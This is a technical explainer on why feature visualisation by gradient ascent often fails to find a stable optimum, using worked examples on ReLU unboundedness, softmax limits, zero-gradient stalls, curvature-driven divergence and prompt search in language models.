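# When feature visualisation by gradient ascent finds no stable optimum: causes, detection and effect on interpretation

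## How does feature visualisation by gradient ascent work, and what would count as a stable result?

Feature visualisation is an interpretability method for studying what the parts of a trained neural network detect. A program starts with an image of random noise, changes it a little at a time to make one chosen part of the network more active, and stops after some number of steps. A researcher reads the final image as a picture of what that part detects.

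Feature visualisation has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe feature visualisation as a similar search for the preferred stimuli of an artificial neuron. If a neuron responds strongly to an existing photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph doesn't show whether the bird or the branch matters to the neuron. The advantage of building an image up from noise is that its patterns appear because they raise the neuron's activation.

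### Units, activations and the gradient

An image network passes pixel values through a sequence of layers, each of which computes new numbers from earlier ones. A unit is the part of this computation that the researcher chooses to visualise. It may be a neuron (a single number), a channel (the grid of numbers that one filter produces as it slides across the image) or an output class. The unit's activation for an input x is a number f(x). For a channel, f(x) is usually the average over the grid.

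Training adjusts a network's weights to fit the data. Activation maximisation, the search for an input that makes f(x) as high as possible, freezes the weights and adjusts the input. It relies on the gradient ∇f(x), a list with one entry for each pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which f would rise if that pixel value alone increased slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Gradient ascent then repeats the update

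x ← x + η∇f(x),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For a small η, one step raises f by about η‖∇f(x)‖², where ‖·‖ denotes length, so the activation climbs as long as the gradient is not zero.

A maximiser is an input at which f reaches its highest value, and a local maximiser is an input at which f is highest among nearby inputs. Gradient ascent uses only local information, so the most we can expect it to find is a local maximiser. A local maximiser's basin of attraction is the set of starting inputs from which gradient ascent reaches it. A run is one optimisation from one starting input, and a restart is another run for the same unit from a different random start.

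Plain gradient ascent on pixels rarely gives a readable picture. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that it ends in noise and high-frequency patterns that strongly activate the unit. These images are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. The paper does not claim to fully explain why the patterns form, but it traces part of the cause to layers that skip or merge image positions, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Many researchers therefore maximise f(x) − λR(x) instead of f(x). The regulariser R penalises unwanted images, such as those in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The objective is the quantity that the ascent increases, including any penalties. Other researchers search only among the outputs of a generative model, a learned prior that keeps the image realistic.

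The choice of f matters too. For an output class, f can be either the probability that the network assigns to the class or the logit, the raw score from which the network computes that probability. Olah and colleagues got better images by maximising logits. The usual explanation is that gradient ascent can raise a probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

### One complete run

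The method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017 is still the usual starting point. They applied it to GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The ascent changes Fourier coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine, instead of changing pixels directly. A run goes as follows.

1. Draw small random values for the coefficients.
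2. Multiply each coefficient by a fixed factor, larger for coarse waves than for fine ones. The coefficients themselves treat all frequencies as equally strong, whereas natural images consist mostly of coarse waves, and the factor restores that imbalance. Turn the result into an image with the inverse Fourier transform. Restore the usual correlation between red, green and blue, which the coefficients leave out.
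3. Pad the image by 16 pixels and shift it at random by up to 16 pixels. Rescale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05, and rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding.
4. Pass the result through the network and read off the unit's activation.
5. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the coefficients.
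6. Update the coefficients with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. Adam is an optimiser that divides each variable's average recent gradient by that gradient's typical size.
7. Return to the second step, with fresh random transformations, until 2,560 updates are complete. Then display the image.

Steps 2 and 3 alter the plain update in different ways. The Fourier coefficients are a parameterisation, a choice of variables through which the ascent controls the image. Changing it amounts to preconditioning: the ascent moves faster in some directions than in others, here faster towards coarse structure, although the maximisers of f stay where they were. The random transformations do change the objective. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the combined problem as

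maximise over z: E_τ [ f( τ( F⁻¹(z ⊙ w) ) ) ],

where z holds the coefficients, w the fixed scaling of the frequencies, F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and τ a random transformation. E_τ stands for the average over all such transformations. The run thus climbs the average activation over many slightly displaced copies of the image, and each step sees only one random copy.

The recipe stops after 2,560 steps without testing whether the image has settled. Olah and colleagues, considering whether the Fourier variables merely speed up ordinary gradient descent, remarked that descent seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially: "it hasn't converged, it's just moving very slowly". A notebook for Lucid, the software library that accompanied the article, shows this progress for one GoogLeNet channel, with and without the Fourier variables and transformations, by keeping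 the image at steps 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048.

### Which units researchers visualise today

By 2023, Fel and colleagues had reported that the recipe failed on modern architectures however many transformations they added. For a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, they reported that the pictures held far more fine detail than natural images do. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reports more positive results from 1,000 steps with Fourier variables and random transformations on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, for both class logits and intermediate channels. Zhu and Cangelosi saw the red and black spots of a ladybird in the pictures from all four networks, though the transformer's were more diffuse. They judged the pictures by eye, so their results do not contradict the measurement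 by Fel and colleagues.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so much recent work visualises the latents of sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active entries, called latents, in the hope that each latent stands for one thing. A latent's activation is a differentiable function of the image, so the same gradient ascent can maximise it. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) did this for latents of the classifier ResNet-18, with penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. For one latent, the image changed from noise to circular shapes and then to golf balls.

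Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied feature visualisation to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images by removing noise in many small time-steps. They used Adam at a learning rate of 0.05 for only 100 steps, and compared latents with raw channels of the same layer. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) shows the preferred patterns of the same three neurons at successive passes through one repeated block, and these patterns grow more structured from pass to pass. The unit can also lie outside an ordinary image network. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, maximised the activity that a model predicts for regions of the human brain. Language models are harder to visualise this way because text consists of discrete tokens and, as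 Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) point out in *ADAPT*, one cannot add a small gradient step to a word.

### The early finding that most starts agree

Treating such an image as the picture of a unit assumes that another run would produce much the same image. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which introduced activation maximisation, tested this assumption. The networks had three hidden layers and were either deep belief networks, in which each layer learns a probability model of the layer below, or stacked denoising autoencoders, in which each layer learns to restore deliberately corrupted inputs. The training data were 2.5 million images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, and 100,000 patches of natural images, 12 pixels square.

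They drew each pixel of the starting input uniformly between 0 and 1. After every gradient step they rescaled the input to a fixed length ρ, the average length of the dataset's examples, so they were searching for the highest f(x) among inputs with ‖x‖ = ρ. They stopped once the activation was barely rising.

A first-layer unit computes f(x) = w·x + b before its nonlinearity, so the gradient is the filter w at every input. Each step turns x further towards w, until x = ρw/‖w‖, which is a picture of the filter. The procedure therefore reaches the same result from every start, except possibly one that points exactly away from w. This is not guaranteed for units in the second and third layers, because their activations are non-convex functions of the input and may have many local maximisers.

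Erhan and colleagues therefore tried nine random starts per unit and kept the image with the highest activation. To their surprise, most starts gave roughly the same pattern, and the highest activations were close to one another. They did not settle whether they had been "consistently lucky" or whether the activation functions in these networks tended to have one dominant peak. They also fed each optimised pattern to the other units and found that most patterns activated mainly the unit they were made for. This is evidence that the patterns are specific to their units, but it doesn't show whether each unit has only one such pattern.

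The evidence for agreement is limited. According to the introduction, all the starts tested gave consistent results, but according to the results section, only most did. The figures show the outcomes of different starts for only four units per dataset, all in the third layer of the autoencoder. The starts were also less varied than independent random directions, which lie close to 90 degrees apart in a space of 144 or 784 dimensions. Two inputs with pixels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.75, which is an angle of about 41 degrees. The nine runs thus explored one region of the sphere of allowed inputs.

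Erhan and colleagues also found that the optimisation no longer converged to a single optimum for patches of 20 by 20 pixels. They suggested that it had done so for digits and 12-pixel patches because these are simple kinds of data.

### Three meanings of "stable"

A visualisation can be stable in three senses, and a result deserves the name only if it is stable in all of them.

A run has settled when the image itself stops changing as the steps continue. Comparing the images Lucid saves at steps 256 and 2,048 is a rough test of this.

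**Restarts agree.** Runs from different random starts end in much the same image, though how similar the images must be is a choice. Bladon and Bent ran five restarts of 3,000 steps for each brain region. For a region that responds to faces, they saw facial features every time, but in a different arrangement. (One of the five published face panels is a substitute, the clearest face their method had produced.) These results agree if similar content is enough, but not if the images themselves must match. Agreement also means little if the starts hardly differ. In Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid, the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.01 by default, while the first Adam step at the 2017 learning rate moves a variable by about 0.05.

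A stable result stays recognisably the same when the learning rate, penalty weight or strength of transformation changes slightly. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found a latent that failed this test. Its image was a muddy texture until they strengthened the random transformations and one of the penalties, and then it became a clean cable-like structure.

A result can have some of these properties without the others. Every run may settle even though restarts produce different images, for instance when a unit has several facets, meaning distinct kinds of input that all activate it. Restarts may also produce the same image under one setting but consistently produce a different one under another.

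The evidence researchers usually have is a curve of activation against step number that rises and then levels off. This establishes none of the three, because the curve can look flat while the image is still changing. Under the plain update, a step with gradient length g moves the image by ηg but raises the activation by only about ηg². With η = 1 and g = 0.01, a thousand steps in a constant direction raise the activation by 0.1, which is barely visible on a curve that has reached 10. The same steps move the image by a distance of 10, which for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is a typical change of 0.09 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Erhan and colleagues' stopping rule has the same problem, so their case for stability rests on the agreement between starts.

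One activation curve doesn't show what would happen with other starts or settings, and runs that reach similar activations can still produce different images. Bladon and Bent optimised the face region once in greyscale and once in colour. The predicted activations were 0.339 and 0.343, but the colour image had high-frequency texture that the greyscale one lacked. One of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's raw channels reached a peak activation of 11.7, far above its normal range of 2.5 to 3.5. Its images showed butterfly-like shapes at one time-step, but at two others they were noise that changed with every seed.

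## When is there no maximum to find?

A run can settle only if the objective has a maximiser. One is guaranteed to exist if the activation is continuous and the allowed inputs form a closed and bounded set. Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 inclusive form such a set, as do images of fixed norm ρ, which Erhan and colleagues searched. Plain gradient ascent on pixels enforces neither limit, and one common way of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 excludes the endpoints, where the maximiser often lies. Even when a maximiser exists, it may not be unique, and for a language model it may not correspond to any text.

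### Activations that grow without limit

Many convolutional networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), between their layers. A network built from ReLUs, convolutions, skip connections and pooling is piecewise linear, which means it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and the activation within each region is f(x) = v·x + a for some fixed v and a. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that every ray from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. From that point on, the activation along a ray in direction u changes at the constant rate v·u. If this rate is positive for at least one direction, the activation has no upper limit and no input maximises it. *Know Your Limits* (2020) describes the same behaviour in classifiers, where scaling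 an input away from the training data can drive the logits to plus or minus infinity.

A unit with two pixels as its input shows what follows. Let

f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂).

Wherever the sum is positive, the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. Each plain gradient step adds η(3, 4) to the image and 25η to the activation. The steps never get smaller, so the image gains contrast for as long as the program runs. To get a maximum, we have to limit the input, and the resulting image depends on how we limit it.

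| Limit on the input | Maximiser | Activation there |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Grows without limit |
| Length fixed at ρ | ρ(0.6, 0.8) | 5ρ |
| Pixel values between 0 and 1 | (1, 1) | 7 |
| Penalty λ‖x‖² | (3, 4)/(2λ) | 25/(2λ) |

On the circle of radius ρ, the best input points in the same direction as the weights. In the unit square, both pixels go to their upper limit because both weights are positive. With the penalty, the ascent stops where the gradient (3, 4) − 2λx is zero. Halving λ doubles the input at that point, from (3, 4) at λ = 0.5 to (6, 8) at λ = 0.25.

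These pictures all show the same unit, but they support different readings of it. On the circle and under the penalty, the second pixel is a third brighter than the first because the weights are in the ratio 4 to 3. In the square, the two pixels are equally bright, and a unit with weights 1 and 100 would produce the same picture. With many pixels, a linear unit's maximiser in the box from 0 to 1 is white where the weight is positive and black where it is negative, so it doesn't show how large the weights are. The constraint helps to determine the image, and a reader who doesn't know the constraint may attribute its effects to the unit. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping the pixels of their digit images between 0 and 1 and got worse results. They considered this constraint unnecessary because they wanted a picture that resembled a filter, which doesn't have to be a valid digit image.

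A penalty creates a maximum only if it eventually outgrows the activation. Suppose we subtract λ‖x‖, the plain length, instead of its square. Along the best direction, the objective is then (5 − λ)‖x‖. For λ below 5 it still grows without limit, and for λ above 5 the maximiser is the blank image, so no setting gives a useful picture of moderate contrast. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels does not change when both pixels brighten by the same amount, but each unit of added brightness raises the activation by 7. This objective therefore has no maximum, however large λ is, unless something else limits the brightness.

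Nguyen and colleagues interpret the squared-length penalty as an assumption that images follow a bell-shaped distribution around the average image. On this reading, λ represents how much contrast the researcher expects images to have, so the contrast of the finished picture comes partly from that expectation.

### Limits that the ascent never reaches

An objective can also be bounded and still have no maximiser. A classifier turns its logits a₁, a₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function,

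pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ).

The softmax probability pᵢ stays below 1 as long as the logits are finite, because every term in the sum is positive. Hein and colleagues proved that for a ReLU classifier, under a mild condition on its weights, scaling up almost any input brings the probability of some class as close to 1 as we like. If this happens for the class we are visualising, its probability has an upper limit of 1 that no input attains. They note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. Over the closed box of allowed pixel values, the probability does have a maximum, but it may still be very hard to reach because the gradient fades long before the limit.

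The derivative of pᵢ with respect to its own logit is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It is 0.25 at a probability of one half, 0.0099 at 0.99 and about 0.000001 at 0.999999. If the other logits stay fixed and the logit is a linear function of the image, plain ascent on the probability eventually raises the logit only logarithmically with the number of steps, so ten times as many steps add about 2.3 to it. Ascent is also slow at the start if the initial probability is low. In a classifier with 1,000 equally likely classes, each probability is 0.001 and the derivative is just under 0.001.

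*Feature Visualization* advised maximising logits instead of class probabilities. A logit's derivative with respect to itself is always 1, so this removes the factor that shrinks the gradient as the probability approaches 1. It doesn't create a maximum, though. Without a limit on the input, the logit may increase indefinitely, whereas the probability gets closer to 1 but never reaches it.

Why logits gave better images is less clear. The usual explanation, suppression of the other classes, has a rival in the same article: the softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. Nguyen and colleagues also suspect the optimisation. The gradient of the probability with respect to the image is

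∇pᵢ = pᵢ(∇aᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇aⱼ).

The sum in the bracket depends on the other classes, and the factor pᵢ in front shrinks the whole gradient. The gradient of log pᵢ is the bracket alone, so maximising log pᵢ removes the shrinking factor but keeps the influence of the other classes. This is a useful test because the images should improve if the shrinking factor was the problem.

Reports differ on how well maximising log probabilities works. Olah and his co-authors write in *Feature Visualization* that, in their experience, it seemed no better than maximising raw probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues report that it worked well, but the method they refer to searched with a learned prior. The two reports are compatible, because *Feature Visualization* also says that a strong generative model fixes the problem with probabilities. Adam may also have hidden the difference in the 2017 experiments, since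 its rescaling of the gradient largely cancels a steady factor pᵢ. Both reports are brief accounts of experience and don't settle the question.

Maximising a class's probability instead of its logit also changes what the picture shows, even if the optimisation is perfect. Suppose a classifier of two-pixel images has two classes, with logits 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 3x₁. On the circle of radius ρ, the first logit is highest at ρ(0.6, 0.8). The probability of the first class depends only on the difference between the logits, 4x₂, and is highest at ρ(0, 1). The first pixel disappears from the picture because it counts equally for both classes. Nguyen and colleagues describe the opposite problem for logits in a real classifier. Maximising the output for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the output for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike. Both pictures are correct, but the logit picture shows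 what raises the class's score, while the probability picture shows what distinguishes the class from the others.

The way a program represents pixels can cause a similar defect. To keep a pixel value x between 0 and 1, a program can store an unrestricted number z and compute x = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the sigmoid of z. The sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so if a pixel's best value is 1, as in the unit square above, no finite z is best.

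For a single pixel with weight 1, plain ascent from z = 0 with η = 1 brings z to about 6.9 and the pixel value to about 0.999 after 1,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, z is about 9.2 and the pixel value about 0.9999. This change in pixel value is invisible on an ordinary screen, which shows 256 levels of brightness. The image has almost settled, but z keeps growing without limit, so a stopping rule that requires the parameters to converge would never end the run. A tiny gradient does not prove convergence either, because the gradient with respect to z contains the factor x(1 − x), which is tiny whenever the pixel value x is close to 0 or 1.

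### Families of equally good inputs

Some objectives have too many maximisers. Consider

f(x) = w·x/‖x‖,

which depends on the pattern in the input but not on its contrast. Network layers that normalise their input can have this effect. The highest value is ‖w‖, and every positive multiple of w attains it, so the maximisers form a whole ray.

Plain gradient ascent doesn't choose among them in any meaningful way. Since stretching x leaves f unchanged, the gradient has no component along x and stands at a right angle to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length after one step satisfies

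‖x + η∇f‖² = ‖x‖² + η²‖∇f‖².

Every step with a nonzero gradient makes the input longer. With w = (3, 4), η = 0.5 and a start at (1, 0), the first step moves the input to (1, 2) and the second to about (1.18, 1.91). The activation rises from 3 to 4.92 and then 4.98, close to its maximum of 5, while the length grows from 1 to 2.236 and then 2.245. The final length depends on the starting input and the learning rate, and gives no information about the unit. Rescaling the input to a fixed length after each step, as Erhan and colleagues did, is an easy fix because it leaves only one maximiser.

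Position is harder to fix. Shifting an image shifts a channel's responses but leaves their average the same, apart from effects at the edges and in layers that skip positions. If an image with a dog's head in the middle maximises that average, an image with the head further left scores nearly as high. If the head moves, the gradient does almost nothing to move it back. Random transformations shift the image at every step, so the pattern may drift for as long as the run continues, even when the activation curve is flat.

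*Feature Visualization* (2017) blends two channels in a series of images, and objects can appear in different positions from one image to the next. The article adds a small objective that encourages similar activations in the lower layers. It also lets the images share some parameters, which makes it easier for objects to line up.

Erhan and colleagues proposed that if different starting points lead to different local maximisers, researchers could average the results, keep the best or display them all. Averaging fails if the results are shifted copies of one another, which can happen when the pattern's position is free. For example, averaging two images of a sharp edge in different places gives an image with two faint edges, which may activate the unit less than either original.

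A channel can also respond more strongly to several copies of a pattern than to one. Nguyen and colleagues describe something similar for output classes, where images for "bell pepper" contain pieces of pepper scattered across the picture instead of one whole pepper. They suggest that the network may have learned only local cues such as shiny green skin, or that changing pixels separately may make it easier to add another local piece than to build a coherent object. Concentrating the changes near the centre of the image helped somewhat. However, this selects one arrangement from many, so the object's central position is not evidence that the unit responds more strongly to centred objects.

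Visualising a single neuron at one position removes the freedom to shift, but leaves the pixels outside the neuron's receptive field free to take any value. The receptive field is the patch of the image that the neuron depends on. Pixels outside it have zero gradient, so under the plain update they keep their random starting values. Two restarts can therefore match exactly inside the receptive field and still give images that differ over most of their area.

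### Inputs that correspond to no text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 30,522 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers. For a prompt of fixed length, a maximiser always exists because the number of possible prompts is finite. Trying them all is infeasible, since BERT has about 10⁵⁴ possible prompts of 12 tokens. Gradient ascent can search the continuous space of embeddings instead, but the best point in that space may not be the embedding of any token.

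A small example shows why rounding to the nearest token doesn't help. Suppose embeddings are single numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, at −1, 1 and 3. A unit's activation is 10 at 0, falls to 0 at −1 and 1, and rises again to 5 at 3. Gradient ascent that reaches the highest point ends at position 0. The two nearest tokens both give an activation of 0, while the furthest token, at 3, gives the highest activation of the three.

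*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result in BERT. For each of 924 neurons, the researchers optimised a single input vector over 5,000 steps, with no regulariser, and compared it with every word in the vocabulary. The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, against 1.28 for each neuron's most activating word. The vectors were only about 1.3 times as long as those words' embeddings, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The cosine similarity between each vector and its nearest word averaged 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit" in the same space. For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the most activating one.

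Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words, but acknowledge that the ascent may instead have found adversarial inputs in a part of the space where no words lie. The measurements fit both accounts. A further experiment shows that the method can recover words when the objective is more specific. For each of 100 target words, they chose the 250 neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's own maximum, and maximised the group's average activation. The word closest to the result was the target in 67% of cases, but in none when the group had 10 neurons. Because they used the target words to choose the groups, the experiment tests the method but provides weak evidence about how BERT stores words.

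Another approach pushes the search back towards real tokens as it proceeds. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, fed BERT a weighted mixture of token embeddings and gradually lowered a temperature to force the weight onto fewer tokens. They started from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that activated the neuron most, but the runs did not consistently return to their starting activation.

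Bäuerle and Wexler traced two causes. In one run, "hands" was the most activating word for the position they were changing, but it had a low weight in the mixture early on. As the temperature fell, the search eliminated it and settled on three word pieces that didn't activate the neuron strongly. A token that is valuable on its own can therefore be useless in a mixture. For another neuron, the best word was "for", but none of its displayed neighbours in the embedding space was among the thirty most activating words. The activation peaks so narrowly there that the gradient elsewhere gives little indication of where the peak is. The same technique worked comparatively well when they used it to reproduce the activations of a whole layer, particularly an early one. As with the groups of neurons in the later BERT study, a target made of many numbers constrained the text much more than a single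 neuron did.

Later methods search over the tokens themselves. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use the gradient only to suggest which tokens to replace. The program computes the actual activation of each candidate prompt, so it never has to round a vector to a token. A prompt chosen for activation alone is usually gibberish. They therefore maximise

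f(t) − λH(t),

where t is the prompt and H(t) measures how improbable its text is, on average per token, according to a language model. They keep eight prompts at once, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10, because they found no reliable rule for choosing one value in advance.

As with the penalty on two pixels, the result depends on λ. For one neuron in the 27th layer of the model Pythia-12B, a fairly ordinary prompt, "wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m", produced an activation of 3.02. The prompt "selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m" produced 4.59, but its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is, was 25 times as high. Both prompts end in "the", an adjective and the letter "m". This ending is better evidence about the neuron than anything that appears in only one of the prompts.

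A finite set of prompts always contains a best one, but the search may not find it. Thompson and colleagues ran their method 60 times on one neuron from different random prompts, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Above 5, this neuron responds almost only to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Below 5, many unrelated prompts activate it, so a run that reaches only 2.4 may suggest a different meaning. The search falls short partly because it replaces one token at a time. If an important word consists of two tokens, changing either alone can lower the activation even when changing both would raise it.

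*ContextBench* (2025) extends this method to keep both activation and fluency high. One of its variants uses a language model to help with the prompts, and another regenerates parts of the text around the tokens that matter most.

Cardoso and colleagues question whether fluency deserves so much attention. They tested prompt searches on sparse-autoencoder latents of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Some of these latents may respond to only one token in the whole vocabulary, which they call a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem. On 50 latents, most of them difficult, they ran a gradient-guided search several times from the same prompt. The median gap between the best and worst runs was 0.20 times the highest activation found in a large body of text. Runs from the same prompt can differ because the search picks its replacements partly at random.

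Adding a fluency penalty to this search lowered the activations, and at the one strength that three raters assessed, it did not make the prompts noticeably easier to interpret. Without the penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to receive better ratings (a correlation of 0.645), and those with higher activations than the best example from the text were mostly interpretable. By contrast, unrestricted ascent on the pixels of an image usually produces noise. A likely reason for the difference is that a prompt made of real tokens is already strongly constrained, even when it reads as gibberish.

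## Why does a run keep moving, stall or diverge when a maximum exists?

A limit on pixel values or a strong enough penalty guarantees that the objective has a maximum, but gradient ascent may still fail to reach it. Some runs never leave the starting image because the gradient there is zero. Others overshoot, oscillate around a peak without settling, or approach it so slowly that the program stops first. Each failure shows up differently in the image and the activation curve.

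### Starts that give no gradient

A ReLU has a slope of zero wherever its input is negative. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2)

with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a run that starts at (0.1, 0.1). The sum in the bracket is −1.3, so both the activation and the gradient are zero. Every update adds nothing, and after 2,560 steps the image is still (0.1, 0.1). A higher learning rate doesn't help, and neither does Adam, because no rescaling turns a zero gradient into anything else. Yet the activation is 5 at (1, 1), and a run from (0.3, 0.3) would get there.

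The signs of such a stall are an activation of exactly zero and an image of unchanged noise. If the objective includes a penalty, the penalty still has a gradient, so the noise gradually fades to a flat grey that gives no information about the unit. Random transformations occasionally end the stall when a shifted or rescaled copy activates the unit.

Many units are inactive for most inputs. For example, unit 3b:379, a curve detector described in *Curve Detectors*, has an average value of about −200 before the ReLU and fires in 11% of cases across the dataset. A channel stalls less easily than a single neuron, because one active position is enough to give the channel's average a gradient. Maximising the value before the ReLU also helps. In the example above, that value is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, which has the gradient (3, 4) everywhere. This doesn't help if all the neurons that feed the unit are inactive.

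In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder determines whether a latent can block the gradient. Flovik used a purely linear encoder, whose latents can be negative, so the latent itself never blocks the gradient. An encoder that ends in a ReLU blocks it for inactive latents, as does a top-k encoder, which keeps only the k largest latents and sets the others to zero.

Lucid includes a workaround for zero gradients, which *Source code for visual.redirect_relu* reproduces for PyTorch. During the first 16 iterations, if a ReLU layer would pass back a gradient of exactly zero for the image, the program passes back a substitute that keeps the components that would raise inactive values. In the example, a substitute gradient of (3, 4) with η = 0.05 raises the sum by 1.25 per step, so the unit becomes active after two steps. From the 17th iteration, the program uses ordinary ReLUs, and any unit that is still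 inactive remains inactive.

A partial stall is harder to notice. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) gives the example of a function that applies a ReLU to every pixel and sums the results. Pixel values lie between −1 and 1, so an all-white image gives the maximum. Ascent whitens the pixels that start above zero but never changes those that start below it. The activation curve rises and levels off as it would in a successful run, but if half the pixels start below zero, it reaches only half the true maximum.

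A unit can be useful even if its picture is undeveloped. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) describes networks trained to move simulated robot arms towards a target. One filter in the first layer produced an almost black picture, but removing the filter reduced performance from 81% to 72%. It is unclear from the picture alone whether the filter prefers darkness or the run failed.

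### Steps that suit one direction but not another

Once there is a gradient, the learning rate has to suit every direction in which the image can change. Close to a smooth peak, what matters is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose the objective has curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in another:

f(a, b) = −½(a² + 100b²).

The peak is at a = b = 0, so a and b are the errors the ascent has to remove. Each step multiplies a by 1 − η and b by 1 − 100η.

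| η | Factor for b per step | Factor for a per step | Steps to cut a to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.999 | about 4,600 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | about 460 |
| 0.019 | −0.9 | 0.981 | about 240 |
| 0.021 | −1.1 | 0.979 | the run diverges |

At η = 0.021, every step overshoots the peak in the steep direction and lands 10% further away on the other side. A distance of 0.01 from the peak grows to about 138 in 100 steps. The objective falls faster and faster while the image flips back and forth. If the program clips pixel values to a fixed range, they jump between the limits instead of growing.

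At η = 0.019 the run converges, but it takes about 240 steps in the shallow direction. This slow convergence is hard to see in the activation curve. Starting from a = b = 1, activation has made over 99.8% of its total gain after 50 steps, while a still has 38% of its original error.

Much larger ratios are easy to produce. One example is a penalty equal to the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels in a 224 by 224 greyscale image with opposite edges joined. Its curvature is 16 for a checkerboard and about 0.0016 for a single wave across the whole image, a ratio of roughly 10,000. With the learning rate at 95% of the stability limit for the checkerboard, removing 99% of the wave would take about 25,000 steps. The penalty therefore removes fine noise quickly but barely affects broad variations in brightness. Preconditioning reduces such imbalances.

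Exponential divergence requires curvature. A ReLU network that does not normalise by the input's own statistics has no curvature within each flat-sided region of input space, and its gradient is bounded in length. If a run on such a network diverges exponentially, a squared penalty is a more likely cause than the activation being maximised.

The objective can also be steeper in some directions than in others. Linse and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in their white-image example with leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope s for negative inputs. The maximum is still a white image, and every pixel now has a gradient, but pixels below zero move at only s times the speed of the others. With s = 0.01 and η = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.5 turns white in 50 steps. One that starts at −0.5 needs 5,000 steps to reach zero and another 100 to turn white. Linse and colleagues call this a "race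 of patterns" and expect it to be worse in deep networks, because a signal that passes through two inactive leaky ReLUs has its gradient multiplied by s².

### Kinks that a fixed step jumps across

Near a smooth peak the gradient shrinks, so ordinary gradient steps get shorter as the run approaches the maximum. Near a kink, where the slope changes abruptly, the gradient need not shrink, and the run can keep stepping over the maximum. For example, the function −|x| has its maximum at 0 and a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere else. With steps of 0.1, a run that starts at x = 0.05 alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 indefinitely. The objective is −0.05 at both points, so its plot is flat even though x keeps changing. A run that starts at 0.03 alternates between 0.03 and −0.07, and the objective alternates too. If x stands for the image, the final image depends on the starting point and on whether the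 number of steps is odd or even.

Kinks are common in ReLU networks and occur where one linear region meets another. The gradient is constant within each region, so an isolated peak in the activation must lie on a boundary between regions or at a limit on the pixel values.

Some recipes jump across smooth peaks as well because they fix the length of each step. They use the update

x ← x + α∇f/‖∇f‖,

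which moves the image by a distance α however small the gradient is. On −x²/2, which has no kink, steps of 0.1 from 0.05 alternate exactly as they do on −|x|. Such a run can come to rest if clipping holds every pixel at a limit, but not at a peak in the interior. The formula is also undefined when the gradient is zero, so a program has to treat inactive units separately.

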